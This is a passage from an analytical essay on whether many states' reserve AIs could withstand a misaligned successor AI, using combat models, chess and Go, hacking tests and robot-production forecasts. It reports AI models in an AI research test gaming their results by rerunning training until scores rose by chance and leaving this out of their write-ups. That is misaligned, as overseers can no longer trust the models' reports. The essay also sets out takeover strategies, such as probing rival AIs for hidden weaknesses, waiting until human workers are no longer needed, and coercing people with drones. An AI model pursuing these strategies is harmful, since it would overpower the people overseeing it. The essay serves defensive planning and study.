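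A strike on the successor would also hit some state's territory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage can slow AI development without escalation only if the main parties share some important beliefs, and it counts escalation as a serious drawback. The states behind a joint successor might well disagree about whether it had gone wrong. If one of them bombed a datacentre that a neighbour still trusted and used to run its hospitals, the neighbour could easily see this as an act of war.

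## How far quality makes up for numbers

Whether a misaligned successor attacks, waits or bargains depends largely on its chance of beating all the reserves together. The examples so far have assumed a figure for that chance. Estimating it better requires knowing roughly how much more capable one attacker must be than each of twenty defenders, and how smaller but more skilled sides have fared against larger ones.

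### Lanchester's two laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the best-known answer during the First World War. He imagined two forces shooting at each other, with every unit able to aim at any surviving enemy. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of the two forces, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit of each destroys enemy units. Each force then shrinks in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

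d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the fight:

*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

If the constant is positive, force *A* still has units left when force *B* has none. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

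Now put one attacker against 20 equal reserves, treating the attacker as a force of size 1 that loses strength gradually. If the reserves fight all at once, their strength is 20² × *b*, or 400*b*, so the attacker needs more than 400 times the quality of one reserve. If it meets them one at a time, each fight costs it only 1² × *b*, and all twenty cost 20*b*. Anything above 20 times a reserve's quality is then enough. Groups fall in between:

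| How the 20 reserves fight | Quality the attacker must exceed | Strength it has left if it is 500 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 400 times | 45% |
| Two groups of ten | 200 times | 77% |
| Four groups of five | 100 times | 89% |
| One at a time | 20 times | 98% |

Lanchester's own example was Nelson's plan for Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46. If every ship fought at once, the squares would be 1,600 against 2,116, and Nelson would lose. He planned instead to send 32 ships against half of the enemy line while his other 8 kept the other half busy. Squaring each group separately gives the British 1,024 plus 64, or 1,088, and the enemy 529 plus 529, or 1,058, a slight British advantage even if the ships were equally good.

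The calculation changes when neither side can aim. Gunners shelling a wood where the enemy is hidden will hit more people if more people are in it, so each side's losses depend on both sides' numbers: d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*. The same steps give *aA* − *bB* as the constant. Under this linear law, the attacker must be more than 20 times as good as one reserve, whether the reserves fight together or in turn. A bridge so narrow that only one defender can fight at a time has the same effect.

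So if the reserves fight together, the attacker needs 20 times the fighting quality under the square law, but no more under the linear one. An opponent that keeps improving would soon make up even a factor of 20. If the successor started level with a single reserve and its fighting quality doubled every six months, it would be 20 times as good after two years and two months, and 400 times as good after four years and four months. Raising the number of reserves from 20 to 40 would give the states one more year. Fighting quality might grow much more slowly than general capability, which would make the extra reserves more valuable.

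The equations also assume that *a* and *b* stay constant and that every unit is in range from the start, and they leave out terrain, surprise, supplies and retreat. They don't fit a hidden submarine, which neither shoots nor offers a target until its crew decides to act. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel found that a version of the square law closely matched American casualties on Iwo Jima, but later researchers couldn't fit either law well to daily figures from Kursk and the Ardennes.

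### One method, twenty targets

Lanchester's model is least useful for hacking. In the model, an attacker loses some of its strength with every victory, whereas a hacker who finds a flaw in one system can use it on every similar system at almost no extra cost. Suppose an AI spends $1,000 finding a way into one type of computer and a dollar each time it uses the method. Breaking into 20 different types would cost about $20,000, but breaking into 20 identical computers would cost $1,020. When defenders share a flaw, adding more of them barely raises the attacker's costs, and success depends on whether the attacker is good enough to find that flaw.

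The best order of attack changes too. In Lanchester's model, an attacker does best by fighting the reserves one at a time. But if an AI visibly breaks into one state's reserve in March and plans to attack the next in April, the other states have a month to find and fix the flaw. The AI would do better to attack all twenty on the same day, or to enter each one unnoticed.

Defenders can reuse their work as well. If one state out of twenty catches the intruder, its repair protects every other state that runs the same software, provided those states get the warning in time and believe it.

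### Chess with missing pieces

Extra pieces on a chessboard are harder to overcome than extra computers, and chess players have recently measured how much skill it takes to overcome them. The chess argument for futility was about games in which both sides start with the same pieces, but in odds games the stronger player starts without some of its own. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted versions of that free chess program to play odds games.

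Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an unusually strict test of the chess engine Leela, with prize money and no opportunity to cheat. The humans had 90 minutes each per game, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to a dozen games at once. It started 31 games without a rook, against opponents ranging from good club players to an international master, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. According to another engine, Stockfish, every human winner played with at least 97% accuracy, while some people lost with over 90%. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this pace Leela is about as strong as an international master rated 2400 when it starts without a rook, and a grandmaster rated 2600 when it starts without a knight.

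Extra material helps a player much less when time is short. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes each and two seconds added per move, the same version played grandmasters from the world's top 50 without its rook. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports games with an even larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games, with three minutes each and one second added per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, was sure that its results would get noticeably worse with every extra minute. If war is similar, a state with a week to decide how to use its reserves is far better placed than one with the same reserves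 and ten minutes.

Leela also improved by learning to play with fewer pieces than its opponent. According to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier result against grandmasters at knight odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler looked at a month of Leela's games without a knight and found that it scored 57 points out of 61 in rapid chess, though mostly against weaker players than Komodo Dragon faced. Sadler explains that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, which can mean giving up more pawns. An AI's record in equal contests could therefore be a poor guide to how it would do when outnumbered, particularly if it had practised for that.

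The people who beat Leela often did so by simplifying the game and aiming for endings they knew how to win, where a clever opponent had few options left. States could likewise choose reserves that leave an AI few options. A person with an axe beside a power cable, for example, leaves it fewer than an elaborate shutdown program does.

A successor would also need a better record than Leela's if it had to get through twenty separate contests without losing any. If its chance of avoiding defeat in each was 26 in 31, the same as Leela's without a rook, and the contests were independent, its chance of getting through all twenty would be about 3%. To have an even chance overall, it would need about a 97% chance of avoiding defeat in each.

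### A blind spot in Go

In the board game Go, a weak player has beaten a far stronger one without any extra material. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could consult while choosing its moves to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to amateurs.

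An adversarial program beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs easily learn to spot this trap, but KataGo missed it, and giving it more time per move helped only somewhat. Even when it examined ten million positions for each move, it lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* names five programs besides KataGo that have the same weakness.

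KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that this cut the original adversary's win rate to zero. But when they trained the adversary a little more, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, it won 92% of its games. They also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't legally recapture.

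Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which it nearly always beat the attacks it had already faced. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, still won 81% of its games against the hardened program at a moderate setting, though the adversary did worse when the program searched further ahead. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design, but the ring attack beat that program too.

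This is encouraging, up to a point, for states with weaker AIs in reserve. A program that is more skilled on average can still have a glaring weakness, and a much less skilled opponent can exploit it. But Wang and colleagues could lose as many practice games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. States would need a copy of the successor to practise on, and what they learned might be out of date once the successor had improved.

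The successor could find it easier to practise on the reserve AIs, because an AI frozen by treaty stays unchanged for years. If the successor got hold of a copy, it could test attacks in private until it found a weakness like KataGo's against ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's defences did stop attacks that its trainers had seen before, so whichever side found such a weakness first would have good reason to keep it secret until it was needed.

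### What the board leaves out

Chess and Go players see the whole board, take turns and agree on the rules. In a war between an AI and many states, the AI might not know where a submarine was, and the submarine's crew might not know that a war had started. The AI might also act many times before a government acted once, and a chess player who got ten moves for each of the opponent's would need little skill to win.

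In a war, unlike in chess, both sides can build more weapons, and forces can change sides. The weaker side can also wait, whereas a chess player has to move even when every move makes things worse. A submarine crew, for example, can stay silent for months.

Chess players can also start again after a defeat. Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, whereas a war can't be replayed. An AI could practise in a simulation, but the simulated submarines would be only as realistic as its knowledge of the real ones. Some of these differences between chess and war help the AI and others help the reserves, so the advantage of a rook can't sensibly be converted into a number of submarines.

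### A network with no planted way in

Hacking tests are closer to a real attack than board games are, since the AI works on the kind of network that companies use. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks and sets advanced models to break into them. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest network, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

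The institute had expected the network to last much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had a deliberately weak route for the model to find, but this one had none. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to get in, at a cost of $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen models do in its networks before.

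Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions, some of which made the task easier. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. Other conditions could have made the task easier or harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access. The institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

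Other tests found a smaller difference in skill between the two models than the jump from never to always suggests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

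Both results can be right, because breaking into a network takes many steps in a row. The AI Security Institute's earlier and easier test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Without retries, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Real models can retry failed steps, so actual rates will differ, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn near-certain failure into frequent success. In April 2026, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

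July's model failed in every attempt to break into one network, but November's model succeeded every time. Holders who plan to judge a reserve's safety by testing the successor against it might therefore never see the occasional break-ins they were counting on as a warning.

The test had only one network to attack, so it can't measure how far skill makes up for a larger number of defenders. Its results suggest that breaking into twenty equally hard networks, all built differently, would cost about $3,400, at $168 each. A state could also supply plenty of live defenders. They would make the task harder, but it's unclear how much harder because the test had none.

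### The Riemann hypothesis

In some kinds of work, adding more people of the same ability may not help at all. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

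In Lanchester's model, soldiers' fighting strength adds up, so enough poor soldiers can always beat one good one. Ideas don't add up this way, because a second thousand mathematicians may miss the same step as the first thousand, like the grandmasters who all overlook the same move. States could have the same problem if they set all their analysts to predicting what a successor might do next.

Still, quality alone doesn't explain the proof. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's account, describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Claude could also do more work than any person could. Someone typing one line a minute, day and night, would need 32 years to type 17 million lines.

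Mathematics is also a much easier setting than war, because there is no opponent to hide, change plans or shoot back. A mathematician can fail a thousand times in private, losing only the effort, and needs to succeed only once. All the information is there from the start, nobody has to build anything, and a computer can confirm the answer before anyone relies on it. A successor that planned to sink twenty submarines would have none of these advantages.

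In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable could solve the Riemann hypothesis before it began its takeover. Claude, a real AI, has since proved the hypothesis without showing any sign that it could take over, so the ability to solve such a problem and the ability to seize power now look less closely connected.

Some parts of a conflict resemble mathematics, though. An AI looking for a flaw in a shutdown program can work offline, make as many attempts as it needs and check the results on its own copy. A defender trying to prove that the program has no flaw can do the same. Mathematical skill should carry over well to such tasks, but much less well to finding a submarine or persuading its captain to surrender.

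### Cortés, the Gulf War and the bomb

People who expect a superintelligence to win easily often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the only country with superintelligence could overwhelm the others much as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had perhaps 200,000 people, fell two years later.

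Superior weapons were only part of the reason Cortés defeated the Aztecs. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred Spaniards. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Even at the low end of that range, more than 98% of the besieging army was local, and the siege still took nearly three months.

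A few hundred people ended up ruling millions, so the case supports the claim that a small force can take over a large society. But by the end they were on the larger side. If a successor found the kind of local help Kokotajlo expects, and eleven of twenty equal reserves fought on its side, it would need almost no advantage in capability.

The 1991 Gulf War gives a better idea of how much quality can matter between modern armies. In six weeks, a coalition of about 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost around 240 people to enemy action, or one in every 3,300. Many analysts put this down to new technology such as precision weapons and thermal sights, which let tank crews see through darkness and blowing sand. Others thought the Iraqis were too few or too demoralised to resist seriously.

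The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed both explanations in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Some American Marines fought in tanks designed decades earlier and also had very low losses. Some Iraqi Republican Guard units stood their ground and shot back, but with little effect. Biddle argued that technology and skill had multiplied each other. Iraqi units had dug their tanks in badly and failed to post proper lookouts, and the coalition's new equipment made these mistakes much deadlier. Computer simulations of one tank battle suggested that American losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had avoided those mistakes, or if the Americans had lacked some of their new equipment. Other scholars contested this account, partly over how much the bombing had already weakened the Iraqi forces.

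If Biddle is right, how well the defenders prepare can matter as much as how far behind they are. Twenty states that hide their reserves well and practise using them would be much harder to beat than twenty that only own the equipment. The comparison is limited because the coalition was not outnumbered. A successor might also be good at causing the mistakes it exploits, for example by giving a navy bad advice about where to send its submarines.

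The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Whether this was a decisive advantage depended as much on the size of the American arsenal as on how much damage the Soviet Union could absorb, which was the focus of earlier disagreements. The United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble each one before use, and until 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

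An American military committee estimated in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It concluded that the attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its ability to overrun Western Europe. The American monopoly on atomic weapons also hadn't stopped Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

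Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviets could strike back. Pimpale points out that their opportunity lasted into the 1950s, because the Soviet Union had a bomb before it had a good way to deliver one. Eisenhower rejected the idea because of how many people it would kill, saying that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". An AI indifferent to human life would not have that reason to hold back. It might still share the Americans' other problem, which was making enough bombs, even though one could destroy a city. By the time the United States had more than 2,000, in the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union had bombs and long-range bombers.

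## How fast an AI could build what it needs

In 1948 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had only 50. A misaligned successor AI might also start out with too few weapons. It would also depend on the people it meant to attack, because they would be running the power stations that supplied its electricity.

### Who keeps the power on

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a population of AIs as self-sufficient if it could survive and keep growing after every human had died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, maintain the power stations and repair one another. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach this point within 5 to 10 years.

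Cotra guesses that the world's AIs currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everybody today would probably doom itself, since nobody would be left to run the grid. An AI that cared about its own survival would therefore have to wait, or attack in a way that left it enough workers.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives two very different forecasts of how long it would have to wait. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

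Lee's reasons are mostly practical. Six years earlier, he visited a company called Starship, whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, already seemed to work well. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. A humanoid robot is much harder to make, and it isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and AI companies are improving the brains quickly.

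Chip factories may be the hardest part to take over. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Cotra replies that AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, which gives everyone involved a strong reason to train AIs on what those workers know. A sufficiently capable AI might also rediscover that knowledge by trial and error.

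An AI might not need robots for everything, because it could direct people without expertise through cameras and earpieces. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the people, if the people put up with it. But he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because mines, telephone poles, crawl spaces and forests all over the world need workers on site.

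The number of workers an AI needs matters for reserves. If it needs tens of millions in a hundred countries, many of those workers could refuse to help it once it had attacked. Cotra points out that once it needs only a few thousand, it could manage with people it had coerced and people who wanted to help.

### Sixteen thousand humanoids

Robot makers would have to expand enormously to replace those workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with around 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners). Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

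They then consider a scenario in which robots can suddenly do most manual work and money is unlimited. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting an American car plant might take only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

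The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of the type used in hips and thighs each year. A humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Gearbox makers could expand production, since the work doesn't need the extreme precision of chip-making.

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, new factories produce 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a better guide to what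 people could do in a hurry than to what a superintelligence could do.

War has sped up factory production before. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling about every eight months. Output of synthetic rubber grew even faster, at 4.65-fold a year, but the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

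### Work that cannot be hurried

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, and two of those years are spent on physical tests that nobody can hurry, such as waiting to see whether a seal corrodes in seawater. An AI that did everything else instantly would still need two years, so even unlimited intelligence would make this programme at most five times as fast.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, and the rule is now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work can't be speeded up and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

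1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

If *f* is a fifth, an AI that does the rest of the work ten times as fast finishes the programme about 3.6 times as fast. An AI that does the rest a thousand times as fast still finishes the programme just under 5 times as fast.

The fraction could shrink, however. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to design better experiments and need fewer of them. If it needed only half the testing, the ten-year programme would take one year instead of two. It could also run tests side by side, but then it would need more test sites, which people might notice.

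The AI could also choose weapons that need little testing. If only 1% of the work on a hacking tool can't be sped up, the AI could finish the tool at most 100 times faster, and it can test such a tool on its own machines in seconds. Finding submarines is at the other extreme, because somebody has to build any sensor the AI designs in large numbers, put it in the ocean and check that it works there. Amdahl's law therefore protects hidden submarines much more than computers.

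*AI 2027* allows for a bottleneck of this kind. In the story's September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a human, which is like having 15 million researchers. Progress in AI algorithms speeds up only about 50-fold, because there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments the copies think of. If no amount of thinking could raise that speedup above 50-fold, the part that can't be hurried would be 2% of the original work.

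### What happened when AIs tried to do AI research

A successor that improved itself could mostly avoid building things, since AI experiments run on chips that already exist. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested how well current models can do such research alone. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. Each model had to invent a better way of improving an AI after its main training, using 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. The human researchers' method, called SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

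On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one run scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all.

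Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's results, so even models that had the idea had trouble carrying it out.

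This was one problem with a limited budget, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have a year ago. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a successor several years from now could do. But the experiments were about as easy to run as experiments get, since they needed no parts and the only wait was for the chips to finish computing. A model that gives up on a correct method after a few bad runs would probably do worse in a factory, where each run might take a month. An AI that took a lucky test result as proof that its weapon worked could also ruin its only chance to attack.

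### Ten doublings

Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, an industry can grow without hiring anyone. Suppose an AI runs an industry that produces a thousandth of world output, or roughly $120 billion a year, and the rest of the world doesn't grow. Ten doublings would multiply the industry's output by 1,024, making it about equal to the rest of the world's. That would take ten years if output doubled every year, or two and a half if it doubled every quarter.

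The most detailed estimate of the doubling time comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder used the American government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. A steel mill, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the industries that supply those need steel. Binder calculated that if robots replaced the workers, the whole system could copy itself, and so double its output, about once a year at the fastest.

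Binder assumes no new technology, which should make the growth estimate too low. Factories without people could also do without things like lunches, offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the same series. But the basic estimate also assumes that the machine economy reinvests everything and can build new capacity without delay, and relaxing assumptions like these makes growth slower. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss much faster growth in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, including the case for an economy that doubles every week.

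| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, everything reinvested | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | Nearly 17 years |
| Binder, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | Well under 20 years |
| Binder, no fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than to 1 | 15 to 20 years |
| The fast case that Forethought discusses | 1 week | 10 weeks |

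Building would be slower in the early years than any row of Binder's table suggests, because the world has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how the rest of the economy could get an automated sector started. Let *K* be the sector's capital, *g* its own growth rate and *I* the amount that outsiders put in each year. Then

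d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *I*,

and if *I* stays constant and the sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is (*I*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1). Doubling the outside investment doubles the size of the sector at every date. If the sector doubles every year, the extra money eventually puts it only about a year ahead. Doubling *g* does far more, because it halves the time needed for every doubling.

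In *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, Binder acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. He replies that one widely cited estimate, a gain of about 1% of American GDP over a decade, is based on AI staying roughly as capable as it was in 2023. The economists Trammell and Korinek are closer to his view. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research, whereas automating research alone might not. Control of factories could therefore matter more to a successor AI than research ability.

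The estimate's weak point is its assumption that robots can do everything. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the work. The person who reposted the interview on the EA Forum commented that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and amputees have farmed and welded with two metal hooks. Lee would answer that people were nearby to fix those arms.

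Binder also thinks that a few tasks only humans can do wouldn't hold growth back much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all do that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That seems right about growth, but an AI that had grown 20-fold would still stop working if those people stopped. If their task was repairing power lines, they would have far more leverage than their 5% share of the work suggests.

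### Machines that grow themselves

Molecular nanotechnology could make most of these figures irrelevant. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then gets an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins. They form a tiny factory, which builds better machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. The machines then kill everyone at once. In this story the AI doesn't need the grid or TSMC, so it could keep running after everyone was dead.

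Bacteria show how fast something microscopic can multiply. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. A single cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so 60 doublings would produce a tonne of bacteria in 20 hours, though in practice the food runs out long before then. A self-copying machine would also need materials and energy, but it wouldn't need a factory the size of Tesla's.

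Scientists have argued for decades about whether people could build anything like this out of harder materials. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would put molecules together piece by piece. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine's fingers would be too fat to control every atom in such a small space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that cells build proteins all the time without such fingers. Smalley replied that living things do their chemistry in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, so the argument is still open.

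Smalley's last point matters here because an AI that could design new living things might make a terrible weapon, but it would still need chips to think with. It would have to develop a way to build computers out of biological materials or keep using ordinary chip factories.

Cotra thinks nobody can confidently give the nanotechnology route a very low probability. She imagines superintelligent AIs directing laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, perhaps before anyone has built enough robots. Lee accepts that clever enough AIs would probably find something, but suspects it would take decades. They disagree mainly about how quickly an AI much cleverer than the best humans could invent radically new technology. Amdahl's law applies to invention too. Microscopic experiments can be quick and cheap, and an AI could run thousands at once, but it would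 still have to run them and learn from the failures.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that nanotechnology is impossible and argues that an AI could win without it. The AI would have robots build more robots for about a year, possibly underground, and the main difficulty would be building chip factories. The essay concedes that the AI's industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and that hiding it could be hard. A year is also far faster than Binder's estimates allow, unless the AI starts with a large share of the world's industry. The essay adds that the AI might gain more by taking power in other countries than by fighting them.

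### An AI that already runs the factories

States that make a joint successor may give it that power themselves. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 offers in November 2027 to improve power plants and datacentres and to help with defence research. The committee overseeing it is delighted and grants it more autonomy in all these areas.

The strongest objection to relying on bottlenecks for protection is that a successor may start with a large share of world output. An AI that starts with a thousandth needs ten doublings to match the world's starting output, but a successor that starts with a tenth needs a little over three, and one that starts with half needs only one. It may need none if the states have also put it in charge of their forces, because it would already have missiles and drones that human engineers had spent decades testing, and could skip the two years of testing in the weapons programme.

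The AI would also not need to hide its growth. Governments would want it to build robots and open mines, since that is how it would make people rich. Inspectors would see the new factories and report that the settlement was working.

When the successor began running the industry, it would presumably still depend on the same tens of millions of workers. If it attacked while it still needed them, they might walk out or die in the attack, so it would have a strong reason to wait until robots had replaced them. By then, most of the states' reserves would be older too.

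The powers could try to stop that from happening. Cotra wants somebody to map everything that AI production depends on, count the people it needs and track how the number changes. A treaty could go further and reserve certain jobs for people, such as maintaining chip-making machines and high-voltage transformers. By Binder's reasoning, this would slow growth little at first, since an economy that kept people in one task out of 20 could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them, which would take more than four years at one doubling a year. After that, the rule would start to hold growth back, and governments would be under pressure to drop it.

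Binder doubts that countries could resist full automation for long, because any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than the others. The members of a settlement would have less to fear from each other if a single successor ran industry for all of them. They would still have to keep the successor from learning the protected jobs by watching people do them, and from building a second set of machines that needed no people.

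The rule would also fail if the successor could force people to work. Technicians are a kind of reserve because they can walk out, and they would probably stop being one if the successor could post an armed drone outside the door. Keeping the successor dependent on human workers is therefore much more useful if the states also keep it from commanding their police and armed forces.

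## Whether separate reserves would survive an attack

If a successor attacked, the states would need at least one useful reserve to survive. Spreading the reserves among many holders makes that more likely, as long as the reserves don't all fail for the same reason.

### Twenty reserves and one flaw

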